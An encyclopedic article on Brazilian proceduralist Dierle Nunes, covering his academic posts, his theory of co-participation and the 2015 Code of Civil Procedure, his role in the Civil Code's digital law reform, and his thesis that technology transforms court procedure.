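# Dierle Nunes, Brazilian scholar of civil procedure and technology law

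## Education, teaching, law practice and public roles

Dierle José Coelho Nunes is a Brazilian lawyer who teaches procedural law in Belo Horizonte, at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) and the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas). Nunes's early work, including a 2008 book, dealt with the role the parties to a lawsuit should have in the decision. Nunes later joined the jurists who advised the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, on the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure. Nunes then wrote books and articles on technology and artificial intelligence in the courts, and in 2024 served on the Senate commission that proposed adding a book on digital law to the country's Civil Code.

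A proceduralist studies how courts conduct cases, including who may sue, what each side may submit and answer, what counts as proof, how a judge must justify a ruling, and who may appeal. Brazil came late to codes of procedure. Salomão (2025), in *O Superior Tribunal de Justiça e os 10 anos do CPC*, recounts that the field began there without the codification typical of continental Europe, and cites a 2011 work by Picardi and Nunes. The present code, Law 13.105 of 2015 (the 2015 Code), has been in force since March 2016. It is separate from the Civil Code of 2002, which covers contracts, property, family and inheritance. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of Brazil's courts. It does not decide lawsuits, but it issues the courts' rules on AI, including Resolution 332 of 2020, which requires fairness, transparency and accountability.

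Nunes, a scholar of civil procedure, is consulted about AI partly because of the state of the courts. In *Entrevista com Humberto Theodoro Júnior*, a 2025 interview by Andrade, Murici and Nunes about the first ten years of the 2015 Code, Theodoro, a retired appeal judge who had worked on the Code's first draft, said that an enormous pile of cases remained and that final rulings still took too long. Courts under that load look for software. But a program that sorts incoming cases or proposes a ruling does work that procedural law regulates, so it raises the field's old questions about what the judge may rely on and whether the parties get to see it and answer it. Nunes goes further with his thesis of the technological turn (*virada tecnológica*), which holds that technology changes the institutions of procedure themselves and not only the medium in which they run.

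### Degrees and university posts

Almost all public information about Nunes's education comes from Nunes's own account. The author note to Nunes's *Virada tecnológica no direito processual e etapas do emprego da tecnologia* (2022) lists a master's degree in procedural law from PUC Minas and a doctorate in the same field from "PUC Minas/Università degli Studi di Roma 'La Sapienza'". The note to the 2025 interview has nearly the same wording. The slash could mean a joint degree or a Brazilian doctorate with a research stay in Rome.

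There are two weak signs that Nunes's doctorate may have been a joint degree. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, introducing him at a hearing in October 2025, called him a doctor of PUC Minas and of La Sapienza, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), but Pacheco was presumably reading from a résumé. The other sign is in the author notes to the interview with Theodoro. Andrade spent part of a doctorate in Brussels, and Andrade's note uses the usual Brazilian term for such a stay, a "sandwich" period. Nunes's note doesn't use the term, but people word their author notes as they please. These documents don't settle whether the degree was joint, and none gives the year of either of his degrees.

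In 2022 Nunes was *professor adjunto* at UFMG and PUC Minas and a permanent member of the graduate faculty in law at PUC Minas. In Brazil's federal universities, including UFMG, *professor adjunto* is a regular career rank, one below associate professor, unlike "adjunct" in the United States. By the first half of 2025 Nunes was signing as associate professor of both universities, so the promotion came between 2022 and then. The notes that list these titles do not give a starting year for the teaching at either university.

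All master's and doctoral research in law at UFMG takes place within collective projects, and UFMG's *Collective Research Projects* lists Nunes as a collaborator in two of them. One covers the democratic construction of judicial decisions, including procedural guarantees, precedents and the theory of how judges decide. The other covers access to justice, including what digital justice and AI might contribute to it.

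According to UFMG's *Plano de Ensino* (2023), Nunes's graduate course covered topics in comparative civil procedure, with the foundations of procedural law and technology as its sub-theme. Technology later moved into the course title. The 2023 course had places for twenty students and ran for sixty hours on Tuesday evenings. Students were to study the causes of conflicts, look for patterns in them, and design systems to prevent or settle conflicts of each kind. This approach, known as dispute system design, treats a court as only one of several ways to deal with a recurring type of dispute. The reading list included a textbook on the subject, *Dispute System Design* by Amsler, Martinez and Smith, and two volumes that Nunes co-edited on AI and technology in procedural law.

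The course's theme was "Artificial Intelligence and Law" by the second semester of 2025 (UFMG, *Plano de Ensino*, 2025) and "The Technological Turn in Law" for the first semester of 2026 (UFMG, *Plano de Ensino*, 2026). Procedural reform was now the sub-theme. The course description no longer mentioned the causes of conflict and had shrunk to two sentences on the technological turn and the intersection of law and technology. The 2026 reading list also included two books that Nunes co-wrote: a manual of digital justice with Hugo Malone, and a study with Otávio Morato de Andrade of explainability, meaning whether people can find out how an AI system reached its result.

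Nunes's interest in teaching technology predates 2025. The 2023 course description already included the technological turn, and the dispute design textbook stayed on the list throughout. The course's frame did change, from civil procedure to law as a whole. A course plan shows only what a professor announced, however, so his classroom teaching may have changed less, or earlier.

### Law practice and institutes

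Nunes signed the 2022 article simply as a lawyer and the 2025 interview as a partner in the firm CRON Advocacia. Neither note includes the year Nunes joined CRON or the name of any earlier firm. At the October 2025 Senate hearing, according to the Senado Federal transcript, Nunes argued that an updated Civil Code would help people who litigate for a living, "como é o meu caso" ("as is my case").

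In 2022 Nunes also held office in three Brazilian institutes, as deputy secretary of the Brazilian Institute of Procedural Law, executive director of a separate Institute of Procedural Law (IDPro), and director of the Institute of Law and Artificial Intelligence (IDeIA). Nunes was a member of the International Association of Procedural Law and of the Ibero-American and Pan-American institutes of procedural law. The start dates of these offices are missing. The 2025 author note is much shorter and omits all of them, but this is not evidence that Nunes had given them up.

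### The reform of the Civil Code

Senate records cover Nunes's work on the Civil Code. In August 2023 Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to revise the Code within 180 days. Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, presided. The commission divided its work among subcommissions, including one for digital law. The digital law subcommission's first members were Laura Schertel Mendes, Ricardo Campos and Laura Porto, according to *Processo de Atualização do Código Civil* (2025), a guide from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB).

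Nunes joined the commission revising the Civil Code late, as Mendes left. The membership list in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável pela revisão e atualização do Código Civil* records both changes under the same act of 28 February 2024 and lists Nunes as a *titular*, or full member. At the 2025 hearing, Pacheco introduced Nunes as a "consulting member", almost certainly by mistake. That title belonged to specialists such as Vicente de Paula Ataíde Jr., who advised on the legal protection of animals. When Salomão thanked members and consultants by name on 1 April 2024, Nunes was among the members (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024), although the transcript gives the first name as "Diely". Salomão (2025) also counts Nunes as a member in *A atualização do Código Civil no Brasil*.

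Nunes's role concerned digital law. In a speech at the April session, Nunes described being part of the digital law book (a "book" is a main division of a Brazilian code) and working on it with Porto and Campos. It is unclear how much of it Nunes wrote. The session worked from a text that the general rapporteurs had dated 26 February, two days before Nunes's appointment, and the subcommission had already been responsible for the subject for months. Members kept negotiating through March and into April, so the text could still change, but the book's outline must already have existed when Nunes was appointed.

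Nunes used much of that speech to plead for the book's survival in Congress. Nunes had watched the 2015 Code go through the Chamber and warned the other jurists that the parliamentary stage would be far more arduous than the drafting. Nunes's main substantive concern was private autonomy, the principle that people are free to arrange their own affairs, on which contract law depends. Nunes argued that this freedom is harder to exercise in a digital environment, where consent is no longer fully informed, and that this justifies "neurorights", legal protections for a person's thoughts and mental privacy against technologies that can read or influence the brain.

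Nunes was less supportive of a proposed Article 75-A, which would have given legal personality to autonomous digital entities with AI, opening the possibility that a machine could hold rights and owe duties. Nunes called the idea controversial, traced the debate back to the 1960s and 1970s, and pointed out that the worldwide tendency is to refuse machines this status. In the speech, Nunes did not ask the commission to remove the article.

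The commission delivered its draft in April 2024, and the Senate announced receipt of the final report and closed the commission on 23 May, according to the file on the commission's founding act (Senado Federal, 2023). Pacheco then introduced the draft as Bill 4/2025, which would amend or repeal 897 of the Civil Code's 2,063 articles and add 300 provisions. The digital law book has 89 articles, three of them on AI, according to *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Código Civil* (Menna Barreto, 2026). Menna Barreto heads the AI commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers and is a critic of the digital law book.

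By the hearing of October 2025, the main dispute was whether digital rules belong in the Civil Code. Technology changes faster than codes do, so one could leave the subject to separate statutes that Congress can replace more easily. Nunes answered that Brazil already had scattered digital statutes but no common base for them, and that the Civil Code provides that base for private law. To avoid freezing the law, the drafters had preferred principles and general clauses, which are broadly worded rules that judges fill in case by case, to detailed regulation. This answer is reasonable for the three articles on AI but less convincing for a book of 89 articles.

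According to the same transcript, Nunes expected heated debate over another bill, number 2,338, which would regulate AI broadly, so the commission kept its own AI rules to a minimum. AI systems should be explainable, transparent and open to audit, and humans should supervise them. The draft requires consent for AI-generated images of real people. If the person is dead, the heirs can consent, but the use must respect the image that the person built in life. The article on neurorights, 2,027-O, would bar anyone from using neurotechnology to manipulate people's thoughts or emotions without their consent. Nunes also wanted the law to encourage access to neurotechnology where it helps patients recover movement.

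The draft lacked an enforcer. Nunes had told the senators that rules of this kind need to be enforceable, then conceded that Congress might still have to decide which agency would monitor compliance and hold violators responsible. He said he was not attached to the wording and offered to help improve it. Senators had until 3 March 2026 to file amendments. The timetable in IAB's *Atualização do Código Civil Brasileiro* (February 2026) put the general report on 3 June and the final vote no later than 2 July, but these planned dates do not establish that the vote took place.

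## The parties' share in the decision and the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure

Long before the digital law book, Nunes's work on the parties' role in a lawsuit led to co-participation (*comparticipação*), a model of procedure in which the judge and the parties build the decision together and none of them dominates. The judge still decides, but may rely only on points the parties had a chance to argue and must answer the arguments they made.

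### Co-participation and its rivals

The model rests on the right to be heard (*contraditório*), which Article 5 of Brazil's Constitution guarantees. Lawyers traditionally took this to mean that each side is told what the other has filed and may reply. On that reading, a judge could listen to both sides in silence and then rule on a point neither had raised. Nunes's 2008 book, *Processo Jurisdicional Democrático*, treats the right more broadly, as a guarantee of influence and a protection against surprise. The book pairs co-participation with "polycentrism", a procedure with no central figure in which each participant has a distinct role.

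Nunes restated the model in English in "What is left of Klein?", an essay in Civil Procedure Review (2015) written in honour of Nicola Picardi, the Italian proceduralist who supervised his research in Rome in 2005–2006. Franz Klein designed the Austrian code of civil procedure of 1895. Before Klein, lawyers ran civil cases as private quarrels. Klein thought that lawsuits harmed society, so the Austrian code put judges in charge of the substance of the case as well as its timetable. Judges could look for facts on their own initiative and help the weaker side.

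Nunes doesn't dispute that Klein had a real problem to solve, and quotes Picardi's reading that Klein's judge would step in only where the parties failed to collaborate. But Nunes objects that in many countries the judge's help later turned into authority and the parties became assistants. Judicial activism meant to protect the weak often favoured banks and other large economic groups instead.

Article 190 of the 2015 Code lets the parties agree to change the procedure in their own case. Nunes thinks some Brazilian authors read it too broadly, reviving theories of the will that scholars of private law have abandoned. Nunes wants the judge to supervise such agreements but does not reject them. Under Article 190, the judge must refuse an abusive clause in a standard-form contract or an agreement that binds a plainly vulnerable party.

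The closest rival to co-participation is the "cooperation" model of Brazilian authors such as Daniel Mitidiero. In Mitidiero's model, the judge is the parties' equal while conducting the case, stands above them only when deciding it, and has duties to clarify, warn, consult and assist. Nunes objects that theories of cooperation keep the parties beneath the judge and assume a solidarity that has never existed, since "parties want to win and the judge wants to reduce his heavy workload". Co-participation takes this conflict of interests as given and imposes duties to counteract it.

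The objection applies more to Klein's followers than to Mitidiero. Nunes's list of duties (consultation, clarification, assistance and good faith) is nearly the same as Mitidiero's, and in both models the judge makes the final decision. The two models justify the duties differently, but a litigant would rarely notice which one the judge was following.

### The argument

The argument for co-participation starts from the premise that even an honest and learned judge can decide wrongly. In the Civil Procedure Review essay, Nunes gives the example of a judge who refuses an injunction early in a case. That judge becomes more likely to reject the whole claim later, despite new information, because people tend to justify the work they have already done.

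This alone shows only that judges need some check, which an appeal court could provide. Nunes therefore also needs the premise that people affected by a decision must be able to influence it. The reason is partly practical, since they know the facts and have every incentive to find the weak points in a judge's first impression. It is also political, since a judgment is an act of state power, and in a democracy those subject to such an act should take part in forming it. The 2008 book draws here on Elio Fazzalari, an Italian scholar who defined legal process by the participation, on equal terms, of those whom the final act will affect.

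Nunes concludes from these premises that the judge must answer the parties' arguments, though not necessarily agree with them. If a judge can ignore an argument without explanation, nobody can tell whether it had any chance of influencing the result. The duty to give reasons makes that influence visible and lets an appeal court check it.

The argument depends mostly on its political premise. Nunes presents debate as a remedy for judges' biases, but the essay gives no evidence that hearing the parties changes the mind of a judge who has already taken a position. The argument holds without that evidence, because people can have a right to take part in a decision even if their participation does not improve it.

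### Articles 10, 489 and 926

The 2015 Code does not use the word "co-participation". Its opening articles (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.105, de 16 de março de 2015*, 2015) combine the older models by having a party start the lawsuit and the court then move it forward. Article 6 requires everyone involved to cooperate, but the provisions closest to Nunes's model are more specific.

Article 10 forbids judges at any level of the courts from basing a decision on a ground that the parties had no opportunity to address. The ban applies even to matters that judges must raise on their own initiative.

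Article 489, paragraph 1, lists six kinds of ruling that do not count as reasoned. A judge may not simply cite a statute without connecting it to the case, use a vague legal concept without explaining why it applies, or give reasons that would fit any other ruling. The judge must also address every argument that could undermine the conclusion. (The English translation in Nunes's essay has "underpin" here, which reverses the meaning.) A judge who follows a precedent must show that it fits the case, and a judge who departs from one that a party has cited must show that the case differs or that the courts have abandoned the precedent.

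Article 926 requires courts to make their case law uniform and to keep it stable, whole and coherent. A precedent also affects people who took no part in the case that set it. Article 927 therefore requires judges to observe Articles 10 and 489 when they base a decision on precedent, so that later litigants can at least argue that their case is different.

Suppose a lender sues on a written loan agreement. The law allows five years for such a claim, the dates in the file suggest that six have passed, and the borrower's defence does not raise the time limit. A Brazilian judge may raise it on their own initiative, but Article 10 requires the judge to invite both sides to comment before deciding on that ground. The final paragraph of Article 487 repeats this rule for time bars. The lender might then produce a letter from the fourth year in which the borrower acknowledged the debt. An acknowledgement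 restarts the five years, so the claim is still in time, and a judge who relied on the dates alone would have wrongly rejected it.

Article 332, however, lets the judge dismiss the claim before summoning the borrower if the time bar is already apparent, and Article 487 does not require a prior hearing in that case. The lender first learns of the issue from the dismissal and has to produce the letter on appeal. The judge then has five days to withdraw the ruling.

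This exception saves the borrower from having to defend against a claim that can no longer succeed. But it surprises the lender, and asking the lender alone would have taken only a few days. In the 2008 book, Nunes had discussed a similar shortcut, the early dismissal of repetitive lawsuits, as one of the echoes of "procedural neoliberalism". Nunes uses that term for reforms based on judging courts by how many cases they dispose of.

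### Different procedures for different kinds of litigation

A duty to hear the parties is harder to picture in much of Brazil's caseload than in a dispute between one claimant and one defendant. The Civil Procedure Review essay cites a CNJ report that counted more than a hundred million pending lawsuits. In a 2010 article, Nunes proposed varying procedure by type of litigation: individual disputes, collective actions in which one body sues on behalf of a group, and repetitive litigation, in which many lawsuits raise the same legal question. A procedure designed for individual disputes works badly for a hundred thousand near-identical claims against a bank, because it treats each claim as new.

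In 2022, Nunes wrote that the Code had adopted this proposal "em alguma medida" ("in some measure") through its rules on repetitive litigation and the formation of precedents. Under these rules, a court can select a recurring legal question, suspend the lawsuits that raise it, hear the parties and other interested people, and issue a ruling that applies to all the suspended cases.

"In some measure" is about right. The Code gives repetitive litigation its own track, but many lawyers wanted one, and Congress had already created a procedure for repetitive appeals to the Superior Court of Justice in 2008, as Salomão recounts. The track also fits poorly with co-participation, because most of the people a ruling will bind are absent when the court makes it. Nunes has criticised courts for turning a few rulings into standard answers without looking at what is specific to later cases, and in the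 2022 article adds that they usually don't know how many suspended lawsuits a ruling will affect.

### How the Code was drafted, and Nunes's part in it

The drafting of the Code began in the Senate in 2009, when its president, José Sarney, appointed a commission of jurists. Luiz Fux, then a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the professor Teresa Wambier was general rapporteur. Its members included Elpídio Donizetti Nunes, a different person from Dierle Nunes. According to Salomão, the commission delivered its draft on 8 June 2010. The Senate approved the bill on 15 December and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it became Bill 8,046/2010. The federal justice ministry also held an online public debate on the bill (Ministério da Justiça, 2012).

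The Chamber set up a special committee in August 2011, according to a report by the deputy Jerônimo Goergen. Sérgio Barradas Carneiro was the first general rapporteur, and Paulo Teixeira later took over and finished the text. The Chamber passed its version in March 2014, the Senate settled the differences that December, and the Code became law on 16 March 2015. Lawyers disagreed over whether it took effect on 16, 17 or 18 March 2016, until the Superior Court of Justice chose the 18th.

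Nunes's role belongs to the Chamber stage. The author notes to the 2022 article and the 2025 interview with Theodoro both describe Nunes as a member of the commission of jurists that advised the Chamber, and the 2015 essay mentions "technical counselling" there. These are Nunes's own statements. The Chamber's records show that several jurists helped the deputies, in more than one group:

- Goergen announced seven volunteers in September 2011, among them Mitidiero, according to the transcript in Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial* (2011).
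- In another Câmara dos Deputados transcript, the committee's chairman introduced the professor Arruda Alvim as coordinator of the commission assisting the general rapporteur.
- Teixeira thanked Fredie Didier and Luiz Henrique Volpe Camargo for helping to finish the text through weekends and holidays, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial* (2013) records.

Nunes does not appear in any of these acknowledgements, but there is little reason to doubt the membership. Nunes has stated it publicly for years, including in an interview with one of the Code's original drafters, and a false claim would have been easy to expose.

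Nunes wrote in 2015 that the theory of co-participation "guides and partially inspires" the Code. The 2008 book preceded the Senate's 2010 bill, but that bill already banned surprise decisions before the Chamber's advisers began work, and similar rules existed in Germany, France and Portugal. *Substitutivo aos projetos que tratam do Código de Processo Civil* (Teixeira, 2013) shows that the wording of Article 10 was almost final by March 2013. Teixeira's accompanying list of changes credits suggestions to Wambier, Ada Pellegrini Grinover and other professors by name, but not to Nunes, although it covers only changes made since November 2012.

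The list of defective reasons in Article 489 is a better candidate for Nunes's influence because the Chamber added it, but this shows only that influence was possible. Nunes supports the claim that the Code adopted co-participation by citing a 2015 book written with Theodoro, Alexandre Bahia and Flávio Pedron, so the evidence comes from Nunes and close collaborators. Mitidiero was also advising deputies, and the Code itself uses the word "cooperate". Perhaps the safest conclusion is that Nunes was one of several scholars arguing for similar changes.

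### Objections and the courts' response

The most obvious objection to Article 10 is delay, since every consultation means another notice and another wait. According to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, some scholars would dispense with a hearing for the sake of reasonable speed, while others insist on prior debate about every question the court decides. Nunes replies that early debate saves time overall because it leads to fewer appeals and less repeated work. This is plausible for the lender with the letter, who would otherwise have appealed. But in these exchanges, neither Nunes nor those who warn of delay offer figures for the courts as a whole.

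Judges began to narrow Article 10 before it took effect. ENFAM, the national school for judges, held a meeting on the new Code that *Enunciados ENFAM* (Koehler, Peixoto and Flumignan, 2019) presents as unprecedented. The statements approved there, published as *O Poder Judiciário e o Novo Código de Processo Civil*, are not binding, but they show a reading of the law that many judges favored. Under the first statement, the "ground" in Article 10 means the facts behind a claim, not the legal label that the parties put on them. A judge could then apply a legal theory that nobody had discussed, in keeping with the old maxim that the court knows the law. Under the third, a judge need not hear the parties when their comments could not affect the outcome.

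The third statement is seriously flawed because the judge usually can't know this in advance. In the loan example, the time bar looks unanswerable until the lender produces the letter. The first statement is more defensible, since a judge should not have to circulate a draft of every legal citation. But a new legal theory can change which facts matter, and a party who never heard of it had no reason to prove those facts. Jayme, Maia and Vargas, in *Of the surprise decision in the civil procedure*, accordingly reject judicial innovation on law and case law as well as on facts, but concede that the ban causes practical difficulties.

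The Superior Court of Justice has issued both narrow and broad rulings on what judges must put to the parties before deciding. In June 2017 its Fourth Panel, in an opinion by Justice Isabel Gallotti, held that a "ground" is a fact as the law characterises it, but does not include the particular statutory provision that the court applies. This definition is broader than ENFAM's, which covers only bare facts. That September the Second Panel, in an opinion by Justice Herman Benjamin, annulled a federal appeal court's ruling that had ended a case for lack of evidence without first putting the point to the parties. The court has been more protective of judges on Article 489. In 2016 it held that they need not answer every question the parties raise, only arguments capable of undermining the conclusion, and it described this as confirmation of its existing case law. The wording of Article 489 supports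 that limit, but its effect depends largely on who decides which arguments could undermine the conclusion.

In a 2025 interview, ten years after the Code became law, Andrade and colleagues asked Theodoro whether its "cooperative/co-participative" spirit had taken root in daily practice. Theodoro, a supporter of the Code who helped to draft it and is Nunes's co-author, replied that scholars had understood that spirit well and that some rulings reflected it, but that everything was still at an early stage and very far from the Code's design.

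Salomão's ten-year review, also from 2025, is more positive about the courts' work. It covers some twenty rulings of the Superior Court of Justice on matters such as lawyers' fees, the seizure of wages and service of documents by messaging app. The rulings were chosen by how many people read about them on the court's website. None depends on Article 10, 489 or 926, but readership is a poor measure of legal importance. Theodoro saw no need for another deep reform, and blamed the shortfall on courts that lacked the means to apply the Code and on judges and litigants who clung to outdated case law.

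## From human bias and mass litigation to the technological turn

The 2015 Code requires judges to answer the parties' arguments, but a judge can answer an argument without having been open to it. The 2015 essay had already touched on this problem with the example of a judge who refuses an injunction and then leans towards rejecting the whole claim. In 2018 Nunes, Natanael Lud and Flávio Pedron published a book on errors of this kind, *Desconfiando da imparcialidade dos sujeitos processuais* ("Distrusting the impartiality of the participants in procedure"). By 2020 Nunes was editing books on artificial intelligence.

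### From biased judges to software

The 2018 book belongs to a line of research that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. They found that people facing uncertainty decide by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which save effort and usually work but lead to systematic errors, or cognitive biases. Nunes, Lud and Pedron write that psychology has greatly weakened the belief in fully rational decisions, because shortcuts make people overlook relevant information (quoted in Tavares, *Vieses implícitos e técnicas de automação decisória*, 2021).

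The usual legal remedy for one judge's error is an appeal to a panel of judges. In a 2016 book, Nunes and three co-authors argued that a panel can correct bias if its members recognise their own biases. Passos and Duarte (2020), in *Duplo grau de jurisdição, a colegialidade e seus vieses cognitivos*, explain that a panel can fail to meet this condition when its members avoid dissent or push one another towards a more extreme view. They reason from general psychology and did not test Brazilian panels.

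Heavy caseloads make bias worse. Tavares points out that judges with many cases spend little time on each and so rely more on mental shortcuts. Tavares also warns that software can pick up human biases, though it seems like a solution because it has no emotions to distort its work.

Nunes's first articles on AI date from November 2018. One, with Ana Luiza Marques, was about biased algorithms and the risks of letting machines decide. The other, with Medeiros, was about repeat litigants, such as banks, and occasional litigants. In 2022 Nunes restated its thesis that AI tends to widen the information gap between the two groups.

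Nunes explicitly links some of these subjects in the 2022 article. It begins with a series of upheavals in legal thought, including the study of cognitive bias, for which he cites the 2018 book, and the rejection of blind trust in judges' virtues, for which he cites the 2008 book on the parties' role. Technology is the latest upheaval. He adds that the technological turn is complete only when technology is combined with the study of bias and persuasive design, which steers people's behaviour and can either support their autonomy or manipulate them.

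The article also connects technology to repetitive litigation. Nunes presents it as a step beyond his 2010 proposal to vary procedure by type of dispute. He argues that AI could analyse the text of case files to count the suspended lawsuits that a ruling will affect. A company or an individual could use the same data to ask the court to pick a more representative test case.

It is plausible that bias and mass litigation led Nunes to AI, but he does not say so. The inference rests on the dates and on the word "biases" in the title of his article with Marques. A proceduralist in 2018 also had other reasons to notice AI, since the Supreme Court was already developing a system to sort its appeals.

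### The edited volumes and the manual

Nunes developed the subject largely with other people. *Inteligência Artificial e Direito Processual*, a collection on AI and procedure, first came out in 2020. Its third edition (Nunes, Lucon and Wolkart, 2022) had 37 chapters, six of them by Nunes alone or with a co-author, and its contributors included two justices of the Superior Court of Justice. A second collection, *Direito Processual e Tecnologia* (Nunes, Werneck and Lucon, 2022), has an international part of eleven chapters, with translations of Ethan Katsh, Orna Rabinovich-Einy and Ayelet Sela, on whose work Nunes relies heavily. Its second edition (Nunes, Werneck and Lucon, 2024) has almost the same contents. Nunes also published the *Manual da justiça digital* with Hugo Malone in 2022.

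The 2022 article shares its title with the opening chapter of the first collection's third edition. The thesis is probably older than either, since Nunes calls a CNJ resolution of 2020 "recently adopted" and dates his 2010 proposal to "a decade ago". He had already said at a forum in June 2020 that technology made it possible to give procedural law new foundations. Salomão (2022) edited the forum's proceedings as *Inteligência artificial aplicada à gestão dos conflitos no âmbito do Poder Judiciário*.

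### The three stages

The first of Nunes's three stages is virtualization, in which courts move their files and procedures onto computers. He accepts that this stage partly fits the view of technology as only a new medium, under which a petition arrives as a file instead of on paper and the lawsuit goes through the same steps as before.

Even at this stage, he argues, the law of evidence changes. Computer logs can now prove that something did not happen, which lawyers long regarded as impossible and called "diabolical proof". If a bank claims to have warned a customer by email, for example, its server's records may show that no message went out. Web archives can show how a page has changed. The logs of electronic lawsuits also reveal where cases get stuck, which could lead to the removal of unnecessary steps.

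Automation, the second stage, uses software to do repetitive tasks. In the 2020 talk that Salomão published, Nunes's examples included Poti, a system in the state court of Rio Grande do Norte that automates the online seizure of debtors' assets. *O potencial da inteligência artificial para a otimização do sistema de dimensionamento* (Andrade and Nunes, 2023) adds a project in Roraima for serving summonses and one in a regional labour court for scheduling hearings and publishing rulings. Automation shortens the wait between steps but leaves most of the steps in place, and much of it can be done without AI.

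In the third stage, transformation, technology creates new ways of handling conflicts. Nunes compares this to Uber and Airbnb, which built networks for transport and lodging without owning the cars or the rooms. His main example from procedure is online dispute resolution (ODR), the use of software to prevent, negotiate, mediate or decide disputes. He sees the technological turn in all three stages, but most clearly in this one.

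### Modria and the settlement bots

ODR began in the mid-1990s with online commerce. A buyer and a seller in different countries could hardly go before a judge over a cheap item, so the early designers were filling a gap rather than competing with courts. In 2003 eBay hired Colin Rule to build its own system. The company had found that most disputes came from poor communication and were simple and similar enough for a program to handle. Nunes calls the system Modria, the name of the platform that the software company Tyler Technologies bought in 2017.

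Nunes describes four steps. Suppose a buyer complains that a lamp arrived broken:

1. **Diagnosis.** The program collects the relevant facts, such as photographs and the delivery record. For Nunes, this step should also make up for what each side does not know, and it may end the dispute by itself.
2. **Assisted negotiation.** The program sets out where the two sides agree and disagree, then suggests solutions, such as a partial refund, drawing on data from past negotiations.
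3. **Human mediation.** If they still disagree, a neutral person tries to bring them together.
4. **Decision.** In Modria this is arbitration. In Nunes's general version, a person decides in the traditional way or with help from an algorithm.

Modria's makers said that the "vast majority" of claims ended in the first two steps, without human involvement. In the article, Nunes puts eBay's volume at more than 60 million disputes in a single year, and in the 2020 talk at about 40 million a year. The first figure may be a peak, but he gives no source for either. A high settlement rate does not show that the settlements were right. Nunes acknowledges that Katsh and Rule concede that the aim was to keep people trading on eBay, and that even users who lost their disputes became more active.

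Nunes contrasts this with bots that some companies and law firms use to negotiate with consumers. A company that is constantly in court has data on thousands of past cases, so it can predict what a judge would order it to pay. According to Nunes, the bot then offers 30 to 40 per cent less. If the expected award is 10,000 reais, the consumer gets 6,000 to 7,000. Across a thousand such settlements, the company saves 3 to 4 million reais, and Nunes writes that some of these businesses make thousands of settlements every six months. He does not name the businesses or cite data for the discount.

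A discount can be fair. If winning consumers receive 10,000 reais and three in ten consumers lose, the claim is worth 7,000 on average, and money now is better than money in several years. A well-informed consumer might therefore accept the offer gladly. Nunes objects that the bot skips the diagnostic step, so only the company knows what the claim is worth and the consumer cannot tell whether the discount is reasonable.

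This objection is convincing, but it depends on Nunes's own version of the first step. The description of Modria that he quotes, by the American law professor Ben Barton, mentions only a module that gathers information. Such a module may not give the consumer any information, and a company could use a diagnostic form to improve its own predictions. The four steps alone therefore do not provide the safeguard Nunes wants, which has to be a rule about what the program must disclose.

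### Oi and the British Columbia tribunal

ODR can also form part of a court case. Nunes's Brazilian example is the telephone company Oi, which went through judicial reorganisation, an insolvency procedure in which a company negotiates its debts under a court's supervision. An outside manager ran an online platform where Oi and its creditors could negotiate before the usual procedure continued, while the participants in the case supervised. Nunes reports more than 46,000 agreements.

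That figure comes from a chapter by Cesar Cury in the first collection Nunes co-edited. It shows that a court can use ODR on a scale that individual hearings could hardly match. But Nunes does not say how many creditors received an offer or how much of their claims they gave up, so readers cannot judge from his account whether the creditors did well. Oi was also the kind of repeat litigant Nunes worries about.

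British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in Canada, offers a more complete model, with ODR in successive layers. Nunes bases his account of it on an article by its chair, Shannon Salter, and gives no figures for its caseload or results. Salter argues that a private platform can choose users who are willing and able to use its technology, but a public tribunal has to serve everybody. The Canadian tribunal therefore also works by post and telephone, and public tribunals must accommodate people who have disabilities or difficulty reading, even though this adds cost. Unlike a private platform, which can write its own rules, a public tribunal must also follow the law on evidence and procedure.

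Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and law, would reserve the term online dispute resolution (ODR) for private platforms and exclude online courts, because only courts can impose binding decisions. Nunes finds the distinction mostly rhetorical, since online courts often borrow the structure of private ODR. He is right about the structure, but Salter's account, which he quotes at length, gives good reasons to keep the two apart when deciding what duties each has to its users.

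### Is it a turn?

The examples support the thesis unevenly, and most do not support it if the turn means that technology has already remade the institutions of procedure. Logs and web archives make some facts easier to prove, but a judge still weighs them as evidence. Poti does an old task faster. Modria's last three steps (negotiation, mediation and arbitration) existed long before computers.

Two of the changes are more fundamental. The first is the order of the steps. In the "multi-door" courthouse that the American scholar Frank Sander proposed in the 1970s, the court sends each dispute to the method that suits it best, whereas an online court can take every dispute through several methods in turn. The second is prevention. Operators of a platform that records millions of complaints can find that many come from sellers' unclear shipping terms, and fix the terms before more disputes arise.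 Courts mostly act only after someone sues.

Brazilian courts were far from this when Nunes was developing the thesis. In the 2020 talk, he said that the courts made very limited use of AI, mainly to classify cases. In *Diálogos entre processo civil e tecnologias emergentes*, a master's dissertation at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, Senna (2020) likewise found that people still did almost all the work behind the digital interface.

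The technological turn has since become more openly a programme for reform. Andrade and Nunes quote a 2023 text by Nunes in which the turn "has the aim" of restructuring how disputes are handled, using data and working from the bottom up, starting with the causes of conflicts and the needs of the people in them. This position is clearer but harder to test, because slow progress in the courts would count against a forecast, while a reformer can treat it as a reason for more reform.

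Senna accepts the turn as real and asks which theory of procedure suits it. He allows for several theories but places the turn closest to pragmatism, which judges ideas by their practical consequences. This is hard to reconcile with Nunes's version of the turn, because Nunes insists that new techniques respect the constitutional guarantees of procedure and objects to making results the only standard. He and a pragmatist could therefore disagree about the same fast, popular platform.

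### Speed and due process

Private ODR platforms often gain speed by offering weaker guarantees. Sela, whom Nunes quotes, observes that private firms designed most ODR systems and that these firms tend to put efficiency first. She thinks an acceptable settlement may be enough when the alternative is no remedy, or one that costs far more than the dispute is worth. That reasoning applies to a dispute over a broken lamp, but not to a consumer with a 10,000-real claim who could go to court.

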